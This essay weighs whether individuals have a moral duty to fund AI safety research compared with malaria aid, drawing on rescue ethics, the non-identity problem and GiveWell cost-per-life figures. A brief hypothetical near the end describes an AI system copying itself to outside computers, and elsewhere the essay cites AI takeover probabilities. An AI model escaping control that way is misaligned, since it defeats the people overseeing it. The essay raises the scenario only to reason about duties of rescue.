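In the comments, one reader sketched a much more favourable calculation. Suppose AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within 50 years, and $1 billion of safety research would cut that risk by a hundredth. Saving a life would then cost $125. The two calculations differ about a thousandfold, almost entirely because Lewis's starts from a risk of one in 10,000 rather than one in ten. Lewis described his assumptions as conservative, and much higher estimates of the risk are now common, including Ord's 10 percent for AI. But a high risk does not by itself make a gift effective. *antimonyanthony's Shortform* complains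 that people who defend work on extinction risk for the sake of the living rarely show that the risk can be reduced cheaply enough to beat aid. The complaint is fair, because Shulman and Thornley, Lewis and the commenter all state how much risk the money would remove without having much evidence for the figure.

### From a government's duty to a donor's

Cost-benefit analysis treats safety as something citizens buy for themselves. A government that fails to buy it lets down the people it is supposed to protect, but citizens who pay for their own protection are not rescuing anyone. Someone who gives $10,000 alone, by contrast, bears the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit, so self-interest gives them little reason to donate. Shulman and Thornley point out that working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest, even though many would benefit from one. A lone donor therefore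 has to act for the sake of others, as the passer-by does at the pond.

The donor's odds are much worse than the passer-by's, though. If $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, a $10,000 share of it has a chance of one in ten billion, the figure Greaves and MacAskill give. They note that people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle about 35 miles, which carries a one-in-a-million risk of dying, so it is not fanatical for a society to act on odds of one in 100,000. They can find hardly any everyday decisions that involve odds of one in ten billion. They tentatively conclude that intuitions about such small probabilities are unreliable and should not count against the donor's case.

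If we count only the eight billion people alive now, the $10,000 gift would save an expected 0.8 lives, while the same money spent on nets would save 2.5. Those numbers are fairly close, considering how rough the first one is. They make AI safety a reasonable choice for a donor, but they don't show that someone who prefers nets is doing anything wrong.

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for attending to the long run may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. The United States federal government spends about $6 trillion a year, and its laws and agencies can shape events for generations. They note that philosophers, often responding to Singer, have raised many worries about an individual duty of beneficence, and they think the case for institutions may avoid some of them. If the main duty belongs to governments, a citizen might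 do their part by voting and arguing for spending on preventing catastrophes, which costs much less than paying for it alone.

### What has to be true

An individual has a duty to contribute only if the contribution lowers the chance of catastrophe by an amount that someone can estimate at least roughly. Very small chances must also affect what people are obliged to do, not only how much good they do in expectation. If either condition fails, governments could still have a duty to reduce the risk, but individual donors would not.

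How much a donation has to reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on what the duty is supposed to require. If people only ought to help when they can do a lot of good at little sacrifice, funding AI safety has to do enough good to justify the donor's sacrifice. If they ought to fund it *instead of* aid, it has to do at least as much good as aid. If only people alive now count, $1 billion would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by about one in 32,000 to match mosquito nets, which is roughly three times Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for the reduction. A far smaller reduction would be enough if future lives counted too, but that assumes future lives can create obligations, which Mogensen doubts.

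The sacrifice must be small, and the donor must not have to wrong anyone. The high-stakes argument is most convincing for someone choosing where to send money they have already set aside for charity, since they easily meet both conditions. It is less convincing about how much to set aside. On that question, Greaves and MacAskill say only that, even if there is a fixed limit on what morality can demand, most people in rich countries are nowhere near it.

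## The case that the duty covers aid but not catastrophe prevention

Some philosophers argue that we can owe a rescue to a child with malaria, who will suffer and may die without help, but not to future people who will never exist if humanity dies out, since they will not suffer or die. On this view, the duty of easy rescue extends from saving a child from a pond to donating mosquito nets, but no number of missing generations can extend it to preventing extinction. That would remove the largest number from the case for AI safety, since nearly all of the 10<sup>14</sup> lives in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of future lives belong to people who do not exist yet.

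### Preventing harm and giving pure benefits

Pulling a child out of a pond prevents a harm. Buying the child a bicycle afterwards is a pure benefit, meaning that it improves the child's life without preventing or removing any harm. Suppose the bicycle costs as much as the shoes the rescuer would ruin. Letting the child drown to save that money is terribly wrong, but not buying the bicycle isn't wrong at all.

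A defender of Singer's principle will answer that a life is worth more than a bicycle. A fairer test would use a large benefit, such as a pill that costs as much as the shoes and would make a healthy child's ordinarily happy life exceptionally happy. A stranger who declined to buy it would seem ungenerous, but not nearly as bad as someone who watched a child drown. Intuitions are less clear if the pill adds fifty good years to the child's life, so the line between harms and benefits may not be sharp.

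People who think morality can require only the prevention of harm often explain this by asking who could complain. The drowning child has a serious complaint against anyone who walks past, so the passer-by owes the rescue to that child. Floris (2026) observes that discussions of longtermism have mostly assumed instead an undirected duty to do good, owed to no one in particular.

Someone who is never born has no complaint. Derek Parfit thought it would probably be much worse if there were no future people, but in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* he granted that the opposing principles are not obviously mistaken, since we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for nobody.

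### What is wrong with extinction

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

1. Millions of possible people would never live.
2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. They would also go through psychological trauma.

Finneron-Burns assesses these reasons using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Only the third and fourth reasons count under it, because people who never exist can't reject a principle, and the end of civilisation matters only through its effects on particular people.

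How wrong extinction is therefore depends on how it happens. An AI that killed everyone would wrong eight billion people. If everyone freely chose to have no children, and the last generation lived out contented lives, neither of the remaining reasons would apply. If the last people found a world without children unbearable, as they might well, the fourth reason would count against extinction.

Finneron-Burns still thinks we owe something to people who will exist. Finneron-Burns published *What We Owe to Future People* in 2024, and Western University's page *Elizabeth Finneron-Burns* describes an interest in how to balance those obligations against what we owe the world's poor today.

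*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2019) challenges the assumption, shared by Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick, that merely possible people can have no claims on us. If they have claims, extinction could wrong them, but it becomes harder to explain why a couple may decide not to have a child.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the forebears who made great sacrifices for posterity, because it would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns doubts that anyone can derive an obligation from that. Even if the argument works, the obligation is to the dead, and fulfilling it would not rescue them from anything.

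### The non-identity problem

People who *will* exist pose a further difficulty, because what we do now affects which people those will be. Mogensen gives the example of Hiroko, who plans to have a child and learns that she has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and her child will be sighted. Suppose that blindness makes a life somewhat worse but still well worth living.

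Many people think Hiroko ought to wait. But waiting wouldn't help the blind child, who would then never exist, and the sighted child born a year later would be somebody else. If Hiroko goes ahead, her child can't complain that she made things worse for them, since their only alternative was never to live. This is the non-identity problem, in which a choice can make the future worse without being worse for anyone in it.

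Parfit's *Risky Policy* example, in *The Further Future*, applies the same reasoning to a whole society. The society picks a risky policy over a safe one, and a catastrophe later kills or injures thousands of people. These people would never have existed under the safe policy, so if their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them. Slowing AI development would similarly change where people work and whom they meet, and so, before long, which children they have.

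Mogensen accepts that it would be better for Hiroko to wait but thinks it plausible that she doesn't have to. The argument compares two simpler choices:

1. If Hiroko could have only a blind child or no child, she could permissibly have the blind child.
2. If she could have only a sighted child or no child, she could permissibly have none.
3. It would therefore be surprising if she could not permissibly have the blind child rather than the sighted one.

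Mogensen offers this only to shift the burden of proof. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that Hiroko must wait because causing someone to exist with a disability harms them, and Hiroko can bring about similar benefits without that harm. Mogensen replies that a doctor who can save only one of two patients doesn't have to choose the one who would recover painlessly over the one whose recovery would be painful. This reply is weaker than it looks because both patients exist and each has a claim to be saved, while neither of Hiroko's possible children has a claim to be born.

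If Hiroko is free not to wait, raising the stakes doesn't obviously change that. Mogensen imagines her facing the same choice repeatedly. If she may go ahead each time, she may presumably plan to go ahead every time, and with enough repetitions that plan is arbitrarily worse than always waiting. She could therefore have no obligation to wait even when waiting would be vastly better.

One possible solution is to redefine harm. Unruh (2024) discusses a threshold concept, on which people suffer harm when they are badly off by some absolute standard, whatever would have happened otherwise. On this view, the risky policy does harm its victims. Axel Gosseries, whose work Unruh is discussing, rejects this solution, but it fits a pattern in people's judgments. Mogensen notes that people who think Hiroko must wait to avoid having a blind child don't usually think she must wait to have one with superhuman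 senses. Mogensen distrusts the standard of normality behind these judgments and adds that future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements to their lives would come above any such threshold. Even with a threshold, there may therefore be no duty to make a good future even better.

In *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, Gardner also defends harm-based reasons to protect future people, by distinguishing an action's causal consequences from its other consequences. These reasons apply most directly to people who would do the harm. A company that released an AI it could not control might be causing a catastrophe, whereas someone who declined to fund safety research would be failing to prevent one.

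### Happy lives and miserable lives

Most people think a couple need not have a child who would be happy but must not conceive one who would live in unrelieved agony. On this view, known as the asymmetry, reasons to prevent miserable lives can create obligations but reasons to create happy lives cannot.

Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, holds that there is a requiring reason not to create lives insofar as they contain suffering, but only a permitting reason to create lives insofar as they contain happiness. Pummer counts suffering within a life even when the life as a whole is worth living. Hiroko therefore has a requiring reason to wait if the blind child would suffer more than the sighted one, but not if the blind child would only enjoy less.

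*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, by Richard Yetter Chappell, challenges the asymmetry. A couple can avoid having a miserable child for that child's sake, even though the child will never exist. Chappell sees no barrier to creating a happy child for that child's sake in the same way. So it isn't enough to reply that possible people don't exist. A better reply is that a couple who have the miserable child create someone with a complaint against them, while nobody has a complaint against a couple for remaining childless.

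The asymmetry also seems to imply that we ought to bring humanity to an end. As long as humanity continues, some children will be born with terrible genetic diseases and know little but suffering. Their misery would count against continuing, while everyone else's happiness would not count in favor. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by holding that happy lives can justify a generation in having children, despite the risk that some will be miserable, without giving it a duty to have any.

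### Unruh's limited duty

Charlotte Unruh's chapter *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (in a 2025 volume edited by Greaves and colleagues) makes a different argument against the duty. Many philosophers start with a general duty to do good, then add prerogatives that limit what it demands of people. In passages that *In defense of stakes sensitivity* quotes, Unruh replies that the duty is limited from the start, which leaves people latitude in how they help. On Unruh's view, higher stakes cannot strengthen a general duty to make the future go best, because there is no such duty.

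Unruh still counts saving resources for later generations as one of many ways to fulfil the duty to help. In *On our special relationship with future generations*, Unruh goes further and denies that future people are like strangers in a faraway galaxy. Present people bring them into existence, and Unruh suggests that this creates special responsibilities to build long-term thinking into politics, business and society.

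But the same latitude applies to aid. Someone who has helped often enough by volunteering at a local hospice could decline to buy mosquito nets as well as to fund AI safety. Unruh's argument therefore doesn't show that the duty covers aid but not catastrophe prevention. That conclusion requires the claim that malaria harms people, while extinction harms no one except through the deaths it involves.

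### A catastrophe that kills billions

That qualification about deaths matters a great deal because if AI killed everyone next year, it would kill about eight billion people who already exist, each with as much of a complaint as the child in the pond. Preventing their deaths is preventing harm, and by Shulman and Thornley's estimates and by Jones's, those deaths alone would justify a lot of government spending. So the view is compatible with a duty to prevent AI catastrophes, but defenders of that duty can't also count the generations that would never be born.

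The date of the catastrophe also matters. Most people who would die in a catastrophe twenty years from now are already alive. If it happened two centuries from now, all the victims would be people whose existence depends on earlier choices, and whether we can owe them protection depends on how the non-identity problem is resolved.

People disagree about how much of AI risk involves killing the living. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover in the next few decades. MacAskill puts humanity's chance of surviving a takeover at 80 percent, which makes the chance of extinction through a takeover 2 percent, or 160 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. If nine takeovers in ten end in extinction, which is closer to Katz's view, the chance is 9 percent, or 720 million expected deaths. Both figures leave out deaths in takeovers that humanity survives, which could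 also kill many people.

### A future full of suffering

AI could also help bring about a future in which many people are miserable, for instance under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. The asymmetry supports a duty to prevent such a future, and the number of people affected matters again. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen illustrates this with infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after lives that may be too bad to be worth living. It affects only one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. In a future with 10<sup>16</sup> people, that rate would mean more than 30 billion cases. Cutting the rate by a little over a quarter would spare more children than there are people alive today.

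Animals may add far more. Mogensen cites a conjecture by the researchers Norwood and Lusk that caged laying hens and most pigs on American farms have lives that are not worth living. The United States keeps about 340 million laying hens and slaughters about 115 million pigs a year, and those numbers could grow enormously in the future if such farming became entrenched.

Measures that prevent miserable lives will also change how many happy people exist. On some versions of the asymmetry, the resulting future might therefore not be better overall, even though it contains less misery. Mogensen thinks this result would cast more doubt on the asymmetry than on the importance of sparing people miserable lives.

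The view therefore treats the possible results of AI quite differently:

| Possible result of AI | Who suffers harm | Is there a duty to help prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive die | Those people | Yes |
| Later people have lives not worth living | Those people | Yes, given the asymmetry |
| Later people have good lives that could have been much better | Perhaps nobody, because of the non-identity problem | Probably not, unless they suffer or fall below a threshold of harm |
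| No later people exist | Nobody who would have lived later | No |

For longtermists, the lower half of the table can contain most of what is at stake. *Better Futures* gives illustrative numbers on which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, but would then get a future only a tenth as good as it could be. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 2 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Leaving that risk unchanged but making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 72 percent. If nobody in the mediocre futures is badly off, that 72 percent consists of pure benefits, and the view does not require anyone to provide them.

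The view is hardest to accept when the future we would lose is wonderful. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton assumes that failing to postpone extinction matters terribly if we would lose a utopian future, but not if we would lose a dystopian one. The asymmetry explains why losing a dystopia isn't terrible, but not why losing a utopia is. On Mogensen's version, happy lives make the world better, so losing a utopia can at least count as a great loss, even though no one has a duty to secure those lives.

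### Who benefits and how likely it is

The objection that people have no duty to create happy lives does not depend on how likely a gift is to work. Suppose a button were certain to give humanity another million years after everyone now alive had died peacefully. Someone who accepts the objection would still deny that anyone must press it. Now suppose a donation had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion living people from an AI. These people already exist and would otherwise die, so the only doubt is whether such a small chance can create a duty.

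Mogensen also separates these objections. A critic might reject longtermist projects because each future person gets only a minute chance of a benefit. A second objection is that if a project changes who will exist, the people who have better lives because of it would not have existed otherwise, so on the usual understanding of a benefit they receive none. Raising the chance of success would not answer this second objection, but a donor concerned only with people already alive can set it aside and consider only the odds.

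## The case that neither charity nor catastrophe prevention is a rescue

*The ethics of emergencies* (Sterri and Moen, 2020) adapts a case from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Someone is on the way to sell an uninsured Rolex and donate the money to a charity that will use it to save three children from malaria. They see a child drowning in a pond. There is no time to take the watch off, and diving in would ruin it. Most people would say that the owner must dive in. But if the donation were also a rescue, the owner would be choosing between rescuing three children and rescuing one, and it would be hard to see what was wrong with walking on.

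Some philosophers conclude that the pond case is an emergency with its own rules. On this view, poverty calls instead for a looser duty to help or for political action, and perhaps long-running dangers like those from AI do too. Pummer disagrees. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that someone with $6,000 who could save either one person from a pond or two through a malaria charity must normally save the two. The reviewer doesn't share that judgment and expects many readers won't either. Still, anyone who treats the pond case as special has to explain why.

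### Emergencies as informal insurance

Sterri and Moen start by asking why people would want a rule that requires strangers to help each other. People meet most of their needs by themselves or through trade. Insurance suits large losses that strike a few people without warning. If thieves take one car in a hundred each year and a car costs $10,000, a hundred owners can each pay $100 so that nobody bears the whole loss. Insurance doesn't suit car washes, since every car gets dirty and insured owners would take less care to keep theirs clean, which insurers call moral hazard.

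Someone choking in a restaurant has no time to draw up a contract with the other diners. Sterri and Moen therefore see the duty to help as an unwritten insurance policy that covers everyone in return for their willingness to help others in trouble. People would want it to cover mainly serious, rare and unexpected dangers, because otherwise they would have to keep dropping what they were doing. The policy would cover saving a drowning child but not providing malaria nets, since the need for nets is known in advance, anyone with money can meet it from anywhere, and the poverty behind it remains after the nets arrive. They think institutions usually handle constant and predictable needs better.

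This explains the judgment about the Rolex. The policy would be worthless if bystanders could excuse themselves by saying they were on their way to make a donation. It also explains why a passing motorist must take a chief executive with a broken leg to hospital but need not take them to a business meeting, even if the meeting is more important.

The insurance can require large sacrifices. In one of Peter Unger's cases, the owner of an uninsured Bugatti worth their life savings can save a child from a runaway trolley only by diverting it into the car. Sterri and Moen are inclined to say that the owner must sacrifice the car, because people in an emergency have no time to work out whether a sacrifice is too great, and in real life the community could compensate them afterwards. If these reasons explain why people must give up a great deal in an emergency, that duty is no evidence that they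 must give up as much for charity.

Sterri and Moen allow that people may have a duty of beneficence to donate a substantial part of their income. They also think it would arguably be right to let one child drown if that would save a thousand people elsewhere. But they argue that someone who walks past a child drowning in a pond does an additional wrong, by free-riding on a scheme that protects them too.

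But free-riding seems a strange charge against someone who leaves a child to die. A person with a week to live, who will never need rescuing again, must still pull the child out. The insurance account better explains why societies have such a rule than why the child has a claim on whoever is there.

### Meeting the person in danger

Setiya (2023) offers a different explanation in *Other People*, drawing on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to argue that concern for someone as an individual depends on personal acquaintance. A donor knows that some child will benefit from a bed net, but has not met that child.

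Temkin's book *Being Good in a World of Need* (2022) connects the encounter with good character. According to Picchio's review, Temkin holds that directly confronting someone who needs rescue creates a special obligation, which can take priority over the general duty to do good. Human life would be "sadder, bleaker, colder" without the impulse to make costly rescues, even inefficient ones. Temkin's earlier article of the same name gives the example of rescuers who search the rubble days after an earthquake on the off chance that someone is alive. The search would almost never be cost-effective, yet people find it morally compelling.

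*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* goes further and argues that the victim has a right to be rescued. A bystander who can't swim is allowed to threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea if the swimmer won't help someone who is drowning. Few people would accept similar threats against someone who declined to donate to charity. The article suggests that nearness creates this right because, when the two are close, the victim usually depends on this one rescuer, they confront each other as people, and the victim is within the space over which the rescuer claims some control.

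The appeal to personal space is weak, since that space normally extends a few paces and people must sometimes save swimmers a hundred yards away. Dependence on a single rescuer seems more important, but it can occur at any distance. In the article's drone example, an operator spots someone in danger through a remote camera and has the only drone in the area. According to the article, the duty might hold there too. So this account excludes most donations because many other people could make them, not simply because the beneficiary is far away. Testing whether distance matters in itself would require more controlled cases.

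Temkin also questions whether aid rescues people in the way that pulling a child from a pond does. The economist Angus Deaton argues that governments serve their citizens better when they depend on them for taxes, and that foreign aid weakens this dependence. Temkin reasons that one donor's effect on a government is negligible, so each gift may do more good than harm even if all the gifts together do more harm than good. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism* disputes this reasoning about how individual gifts add up. Picchio objects that much of the evidence concerns official aid and economic growth, whereas effective altruists mostly fund health programmes through charities. Deaton himself says external aid has saved millions of lives. His worry is a reason to choose aid carefully, but it gives little reason to doubt that mosquito nets save children.

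### A duty with room to choose

The philosopher Violetta Igneski accepts that people must both save the drowning child and help the distant poor, but argues in *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001) that these duties differ in structure. She draws on Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties. A perfect duty requires a particular act, such as pulling this child out of this pond. An imperfect duty requires people to adopt an end, such as helping those in need, and to act on it, but leaves them room to decide how. A teacher might buy mosquito nets one year and volunteer at a homeless shelter the next.

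A rescuer has fulfilled the duty once the child is safe, whereas nobody ever finishes helping the needy, although they can do their share. This fits how people talk about charity. They criticise someone who never helps anyone but rarely complain that a person gave to the wrong cause in a given month. Igneski does not claim that the perfect duty, the duty to rescue, is necessarily stronger.

It is harder to explain why the passer-by has no such latitude at the pond. In *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, Stohr (2011) asks how any particular act of help can be obligatory if helping is an imperfect duty. One answer, in *Kant’s Moral Theory and Demandingness*, is that the latitude "shrinks away" in certain circumstances. Perhaps the passer-by may normally choose whom to help, but has no acceptable alternative while a child is drowning in front of them. On that reading, the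 pond and the charity appeal could fall under one duty, and how much choice people had would depend on the situation.

Kantians also have a reason to look beyond individual giving. In *A Kantian Moral Response to Poverty*, Igneski describes poverty as a lack of agency and power as well as of material goods. A donated bed net protects a child from mosquitoes but doesn't give the child's parents more say in how their country is run.

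### Whether AI risk is an emergency

An AI catastrophe would be serious enough to count as an emergency, and it need happen only once. But people have warned about it for years, and preventing it probably takes years of research and regulation by many people. In these respects it is more like the risk of flooding, which societies manage with dams and building codes, than like a child drowning in a pond.

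Preventing a catastrophe could become a rescue within minutes. Suppose an engineer on a night shift notices an AI system copying itself to outside computers, and nobody else is there to cut the connection. The insurance account covers this case well, since the danger is sudden and only someone on the spot can stop it. A Kantian could say the engineer has no latitude left. The engineer doesn't meet any of the people in danger, but they depend on the engineer alone. The duty to act looks as strict as the duty to save the child, and it would be absurd for the engineer to excuse themselves by saying they already give to the homeless.

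A donor who could have funded better safeguards five years earlier is in a different position. The insurance account does not obviously require them to pay:

- An informal rescue scheme works because most people are safe when one person is in trouble. An AI catastrophe might endanger everyone at once.
- People who live two centuries from now can benefit from today's precautions but can never return the favour.
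- AI companies might take less care if they expected donors to pay for safety, which is another case of moral hazard.

A related principle leads to the opposite answer. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, anyone who benefits from a practice of rescue owes a fair contribution to it. Sailors are safer because other sailors answer distress calls, so they must do the same, even if they have never been rescued. People likewise owe support to a food bank they may never use. By this reasoning, they also owe something to AI safety work if it makes them safer. A donor in Norway gets no such protection from mosquito nets in Malawi, so the principle supports AI safety better than aid. However, this is a duty to pay for shared protection, which people could discharge through taxes if governments funded the work.

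An AI safety donor does not encounter any of the possible victims, and so does not have the special obligation that a personal encounter creates. On both Igneski's and Unruh's views, funding AI safety work is one of many acceptable ways to help.

Rules for emergencies suit dangers that a bystander can still stop at the last moment. If developers had to make an AI system safe before switching it on, the danger would not look like an emergency until rescue was impossible. So someone who denies that AI risk is an emergency has even more reason to want institutions to deal with it early.

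### Ashford's constant emergency

The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford thinks poverty *is* an emergency. In a defence of utilitarianism published in 2000, which Mogensen quotes, she writes that "the current state of the world is a constant emergency situation", because some people's vital interests are always under threat and modern communications mean that the well-off can always help them. On this view, morality is so demanding because the world is in such a bad state, and it would be much less demanding if the world improved.

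Toby Ord makes a similar point in *Global Poverty and the Demands of Morality*. He compares six million child deaths a year, an older figure, to 40 full Boeing 747s crashing every day. A single crash would lead the news, but the deaths from preventable disease are "an everyday emergency" and go unreported.

Sterri and Moen reply that if people had to respond to every case of severe poverty as they would to a drowning, they could hardly function as parents, friends or workers, and the long-term effects could be very bad. But this argument concerns the burden on helpers. To a child with malaria, the illness is as sudden as falling into a pond, and statisticians can forecast drownings as well as malaria cases. Predictability may show that a health service should provide most of the help, but it doesn't weaken the child's claim where no such service exists.

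University of Oxford's *2017 Lectures* records that Temkin asked whether it matters that the poor, unlike the child in the pond, are often victims of injustice rather than accidents. In *Obligations of Justice and Beneficence To Aid the Severely Poor*, Ashford argues that this difference strengthens the case for aid. In *Severe poverty as an unjust emergency*, Ashford (2018) calls donating a back-up duty, which people have because others have violated a more basic duty not to deprive anyone of the means of subsistence. On this view, giving is no substitute for ending the injustice.

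That idea applies fairly well to AI. The companies that build dangerous systems have the first duty to make them safe, and governments have a duty to ensure that they do. If both fail, outsiders might acquire a back-up duty to fund safety research, while still pressing for the law to change.

### Heavy demands without an emergency

If Ashford is right about why morality is now so demanding, its demands should ease once nobody is poor. Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon’s contractualism*, says as much about a plausible version of utilitarianism. Mogensen challenges this with a simple model of economic growth, based on work by Frank Ramsey in 1928. Its assumptions are as follows:

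- Every generation is the same size, and everyone within a generation is equally rich.
- Each generation inherits some capital, consumes part of it and leaves the rest to earn a fixed return, *r*.
- In each period there is a fixed chance of extinction, *δ*. Apart from that risk, a future generation's welfare counts as much as the present one's.
- A number *η* says how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a 10 percent rise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one.

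The share of output that people should save, if they want to maximise expected welfare over all generations, is then approximately

*s* = (*r* − *δ*) / (*η* × *r*).

With a 4 percent return, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction and *η* equal to 1, this gives 3.9 divided by 4, or 97.5 percent. A generation with capital worth 1,000 units produces 40, consumes about 1 and saves 39. Every generation could have consumed 40 by saving nothing. Under the best plan, consumption takes nearly a hundred periods to reach that level, then keeps rising for as long as humanity survives.

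Nobody in the model's world is poorer than their neighbours, and there is no passing crisis, since the saving rate is the same in every period. The demand arises because capital is productive and the future is long. A higher chance of extinction would make the model *less* demanding. If that chance rose to 2 percent per period, the best saving rate would fall to 50 percent, because fewer generations would probably benefit.

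The economists Brad DeLong and Nicholas Stern point out that the model leaves out productivity growth from other sources, such as new technology, and that including it substantially lowers the saving rate. Partha Dasgupta defends the omission by arguing that "capital" here covers skills and natural resources as well as machines, though he admits to making "outrageous assumptions" about adding these together. In James Mirrlees's more realistic version, people still had to save up to half of their net income. Mogensen adds that even an unrealistic model describes a possible world, and that a moral theory may be mistaken if it gives the wrong answer there.

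Another response is to change what counts as best. Many economists give future welfare less weight simply because it is later. Even at 1 percent a year, though, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death would matter about as much as preventing 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> deaths in 5,000 years' time. Dasgupta prefers to set *η* between 2 and 4, which lowers the saving rate to between 49 and 24 percent. But a higher *η* makes helping today's poor more demanding. When *η* is 2, someone who lives on $36,000 a year must give up as much as half of it to prevent a 1 percent fall in the consumption of someone who lives on $360.

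The model is a serious problem for Ashford's claim that utilitarianism is demanding only because the world is in a bad state. It is a weaker objection to Singer's principle, which is about preventing bad things, because it is not obviously bad if rich people fail to become richer. The model can also help those who think emergencies have their own rules. People in the model would still have to save a drowning child, but it seems absurd that they must also live on a fortieth of their income to enrich their descendants. This suggests that the duty to save the child does not come from a general duty to produce as much good as possible.

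AI safety falls between these cases. Work that prevents a catastrophe could save lives as well as secure a richer future. A world without poverty could still contain dangerous AI, so ending the emergency Ashford describes would not necessarily end the demand for help.

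## What a gift to AI safety achieves, compared with a gift to aid

A donor with $5,000 can look up roughly what the money would achieve if it bought mosquito nets. For AI safety, they can only work out how much the money would have to achieve to match the nets, and then look for reasons to think it would.

### The price of a life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists the average cost of saving a life between 2022 and 2024 as $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine that protects children during the malaria season, $4,500 for cash payments to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their babies for vaccination, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. In August 2026, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $276 million for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates that the grant will avert roughly 67,000 deaths (Coefficient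 Giving, 2026), which works out at about $4,100 each.

GiveWell illustrates how it gets from dollars to lives with a $4,500 donation for nets in Guinea:

1. The nets cover 1,431 people, of whom about 12 would normally die each year.
2. Studies of insecticide-treated nets suggest that this number will fall to about 11.4.
3. The nets last 2.1 years on average, so they avert about 1.3 deaths.
4. The donation also affects what other funders do, and after allowing for this GiveWell counts 1.0 life saved.

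The studies support the second step. The last step depends on a judgment about what other people would have done with their money. One life per $4,500 is also an average. If the deaths are independent, a $4,500 gift has about a 63 percent chance of saving at least one person, and a $45 gift about a 1 percent chance. So even a gift to aid is less certain to save a life than wading into a pond, unless the gift is large.

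GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) lists several doubts about the malaria medicine: other funders might have paid for it anyway, a study of large programmes found smaller effects than the randomised trials did, and wider use could make the parasite resistant to the drugs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Concerns about AMF from GiveWell reading part 3*, disputes an adjustment that raises the estimated effect of nets from 17 to 30 percent. Without that adjustment, the post's own estimate of the cost of saving a life rises from $11,400 to $20,500. The post also quotes GiveWell's admission that better general health might already be preventing all the deaths that nets could prevent, though GiveWell does not treat that as likely.

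### What the aid cuts changed

The United States froze much of its foreign aid in early 2025, which GiveWell says destabilised some of the most cost-effective programmes it knows of. The freeze changed what a donation could achieve in Congo's Ituri province. The Against Malaria Foundation usually buys nets and relies on partners to pay for distributing them. A GiveWell grant had bought 4.4 million nets for Ituri in December 2024, but nobody else then committed to paying for distribution (GiveWell, 2025). GiveWell paid for that too, including delivery to each household, and estimates that the campaign will prevent 5,700 deaths.

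GiveWell had to pay for things that partners used to fund, which raises the cost of saving each life. But its money was also less likely to replace someone else's, which makes a donation more valuable. The $276 million grant was also less likely to replace other funding, because 10 of Congo's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no money for their next round of nets.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, notes that a US bill signed in February 2026 recommitted $50 billion to foreign assistance, but it complains that the money isn't going where it would save the most lives. By July, about $50 million of GiveWell's grants that year had gone directly to gaps left by the cuts, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

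Private money is growing at the same time, and that will probably raise the cost of saving a life. Donors fund the cheapest opportunities first, so each further gift tends to do a little less. GiveWell used to fund programmes it judged at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and in 2026 it lowered the bar to six. Coefficient Giving will now pay $100 for a year of healthy life, about twice what it would pay before, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

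### The break-even sum

Suppose aid saves a life for *c* dollars and a catastrophe would kill *N* people. Spending *B* dollars on safety saves as many expected lives as aid if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by

*r* = *B* / (*c* × *N*).

At $5,000 per life, $1 billion spent on aid saves 200,000 lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the same amount spent on AI safety matches this if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by about 0.0024 percentage points, or one in 41,000. The table repeats the calculation with the price per life from the Congo grant and with the sceptic's highest price, and also for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

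| Cost per life through aid | Lives saved by $1 billion | Reduction needed if everyone would die | Reduction needed if a tenth would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,100 | 244,000 | 0.0030 points (1 in 34,000) | 0.030 points (1 in 3,400) |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 0.0024 points (1 in 41,000) | 0.024 points (1 in 4,100) |
| $20,500 | 49,000 | 0.0006 points (1 in 168,000) | 0.006 points (1 in 16,800) |

GiveWell has directed more than $1 billion to malaria prevention since it began, and estimates that the money will save over 235,000 lives (GiveWell 2026).

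Counting lives rather than years of life slightly favors AI safety, because aid mostly saves small children, who have more years left to live. If a child saved by aid gains 50 years, and the average person killed in a catastrophe would lose the 32.5 years that Lewis calculated, then AI safety needs a reduction of 0.0038 points to match aid in years of life, compared with 0.0024 to match it in lives.

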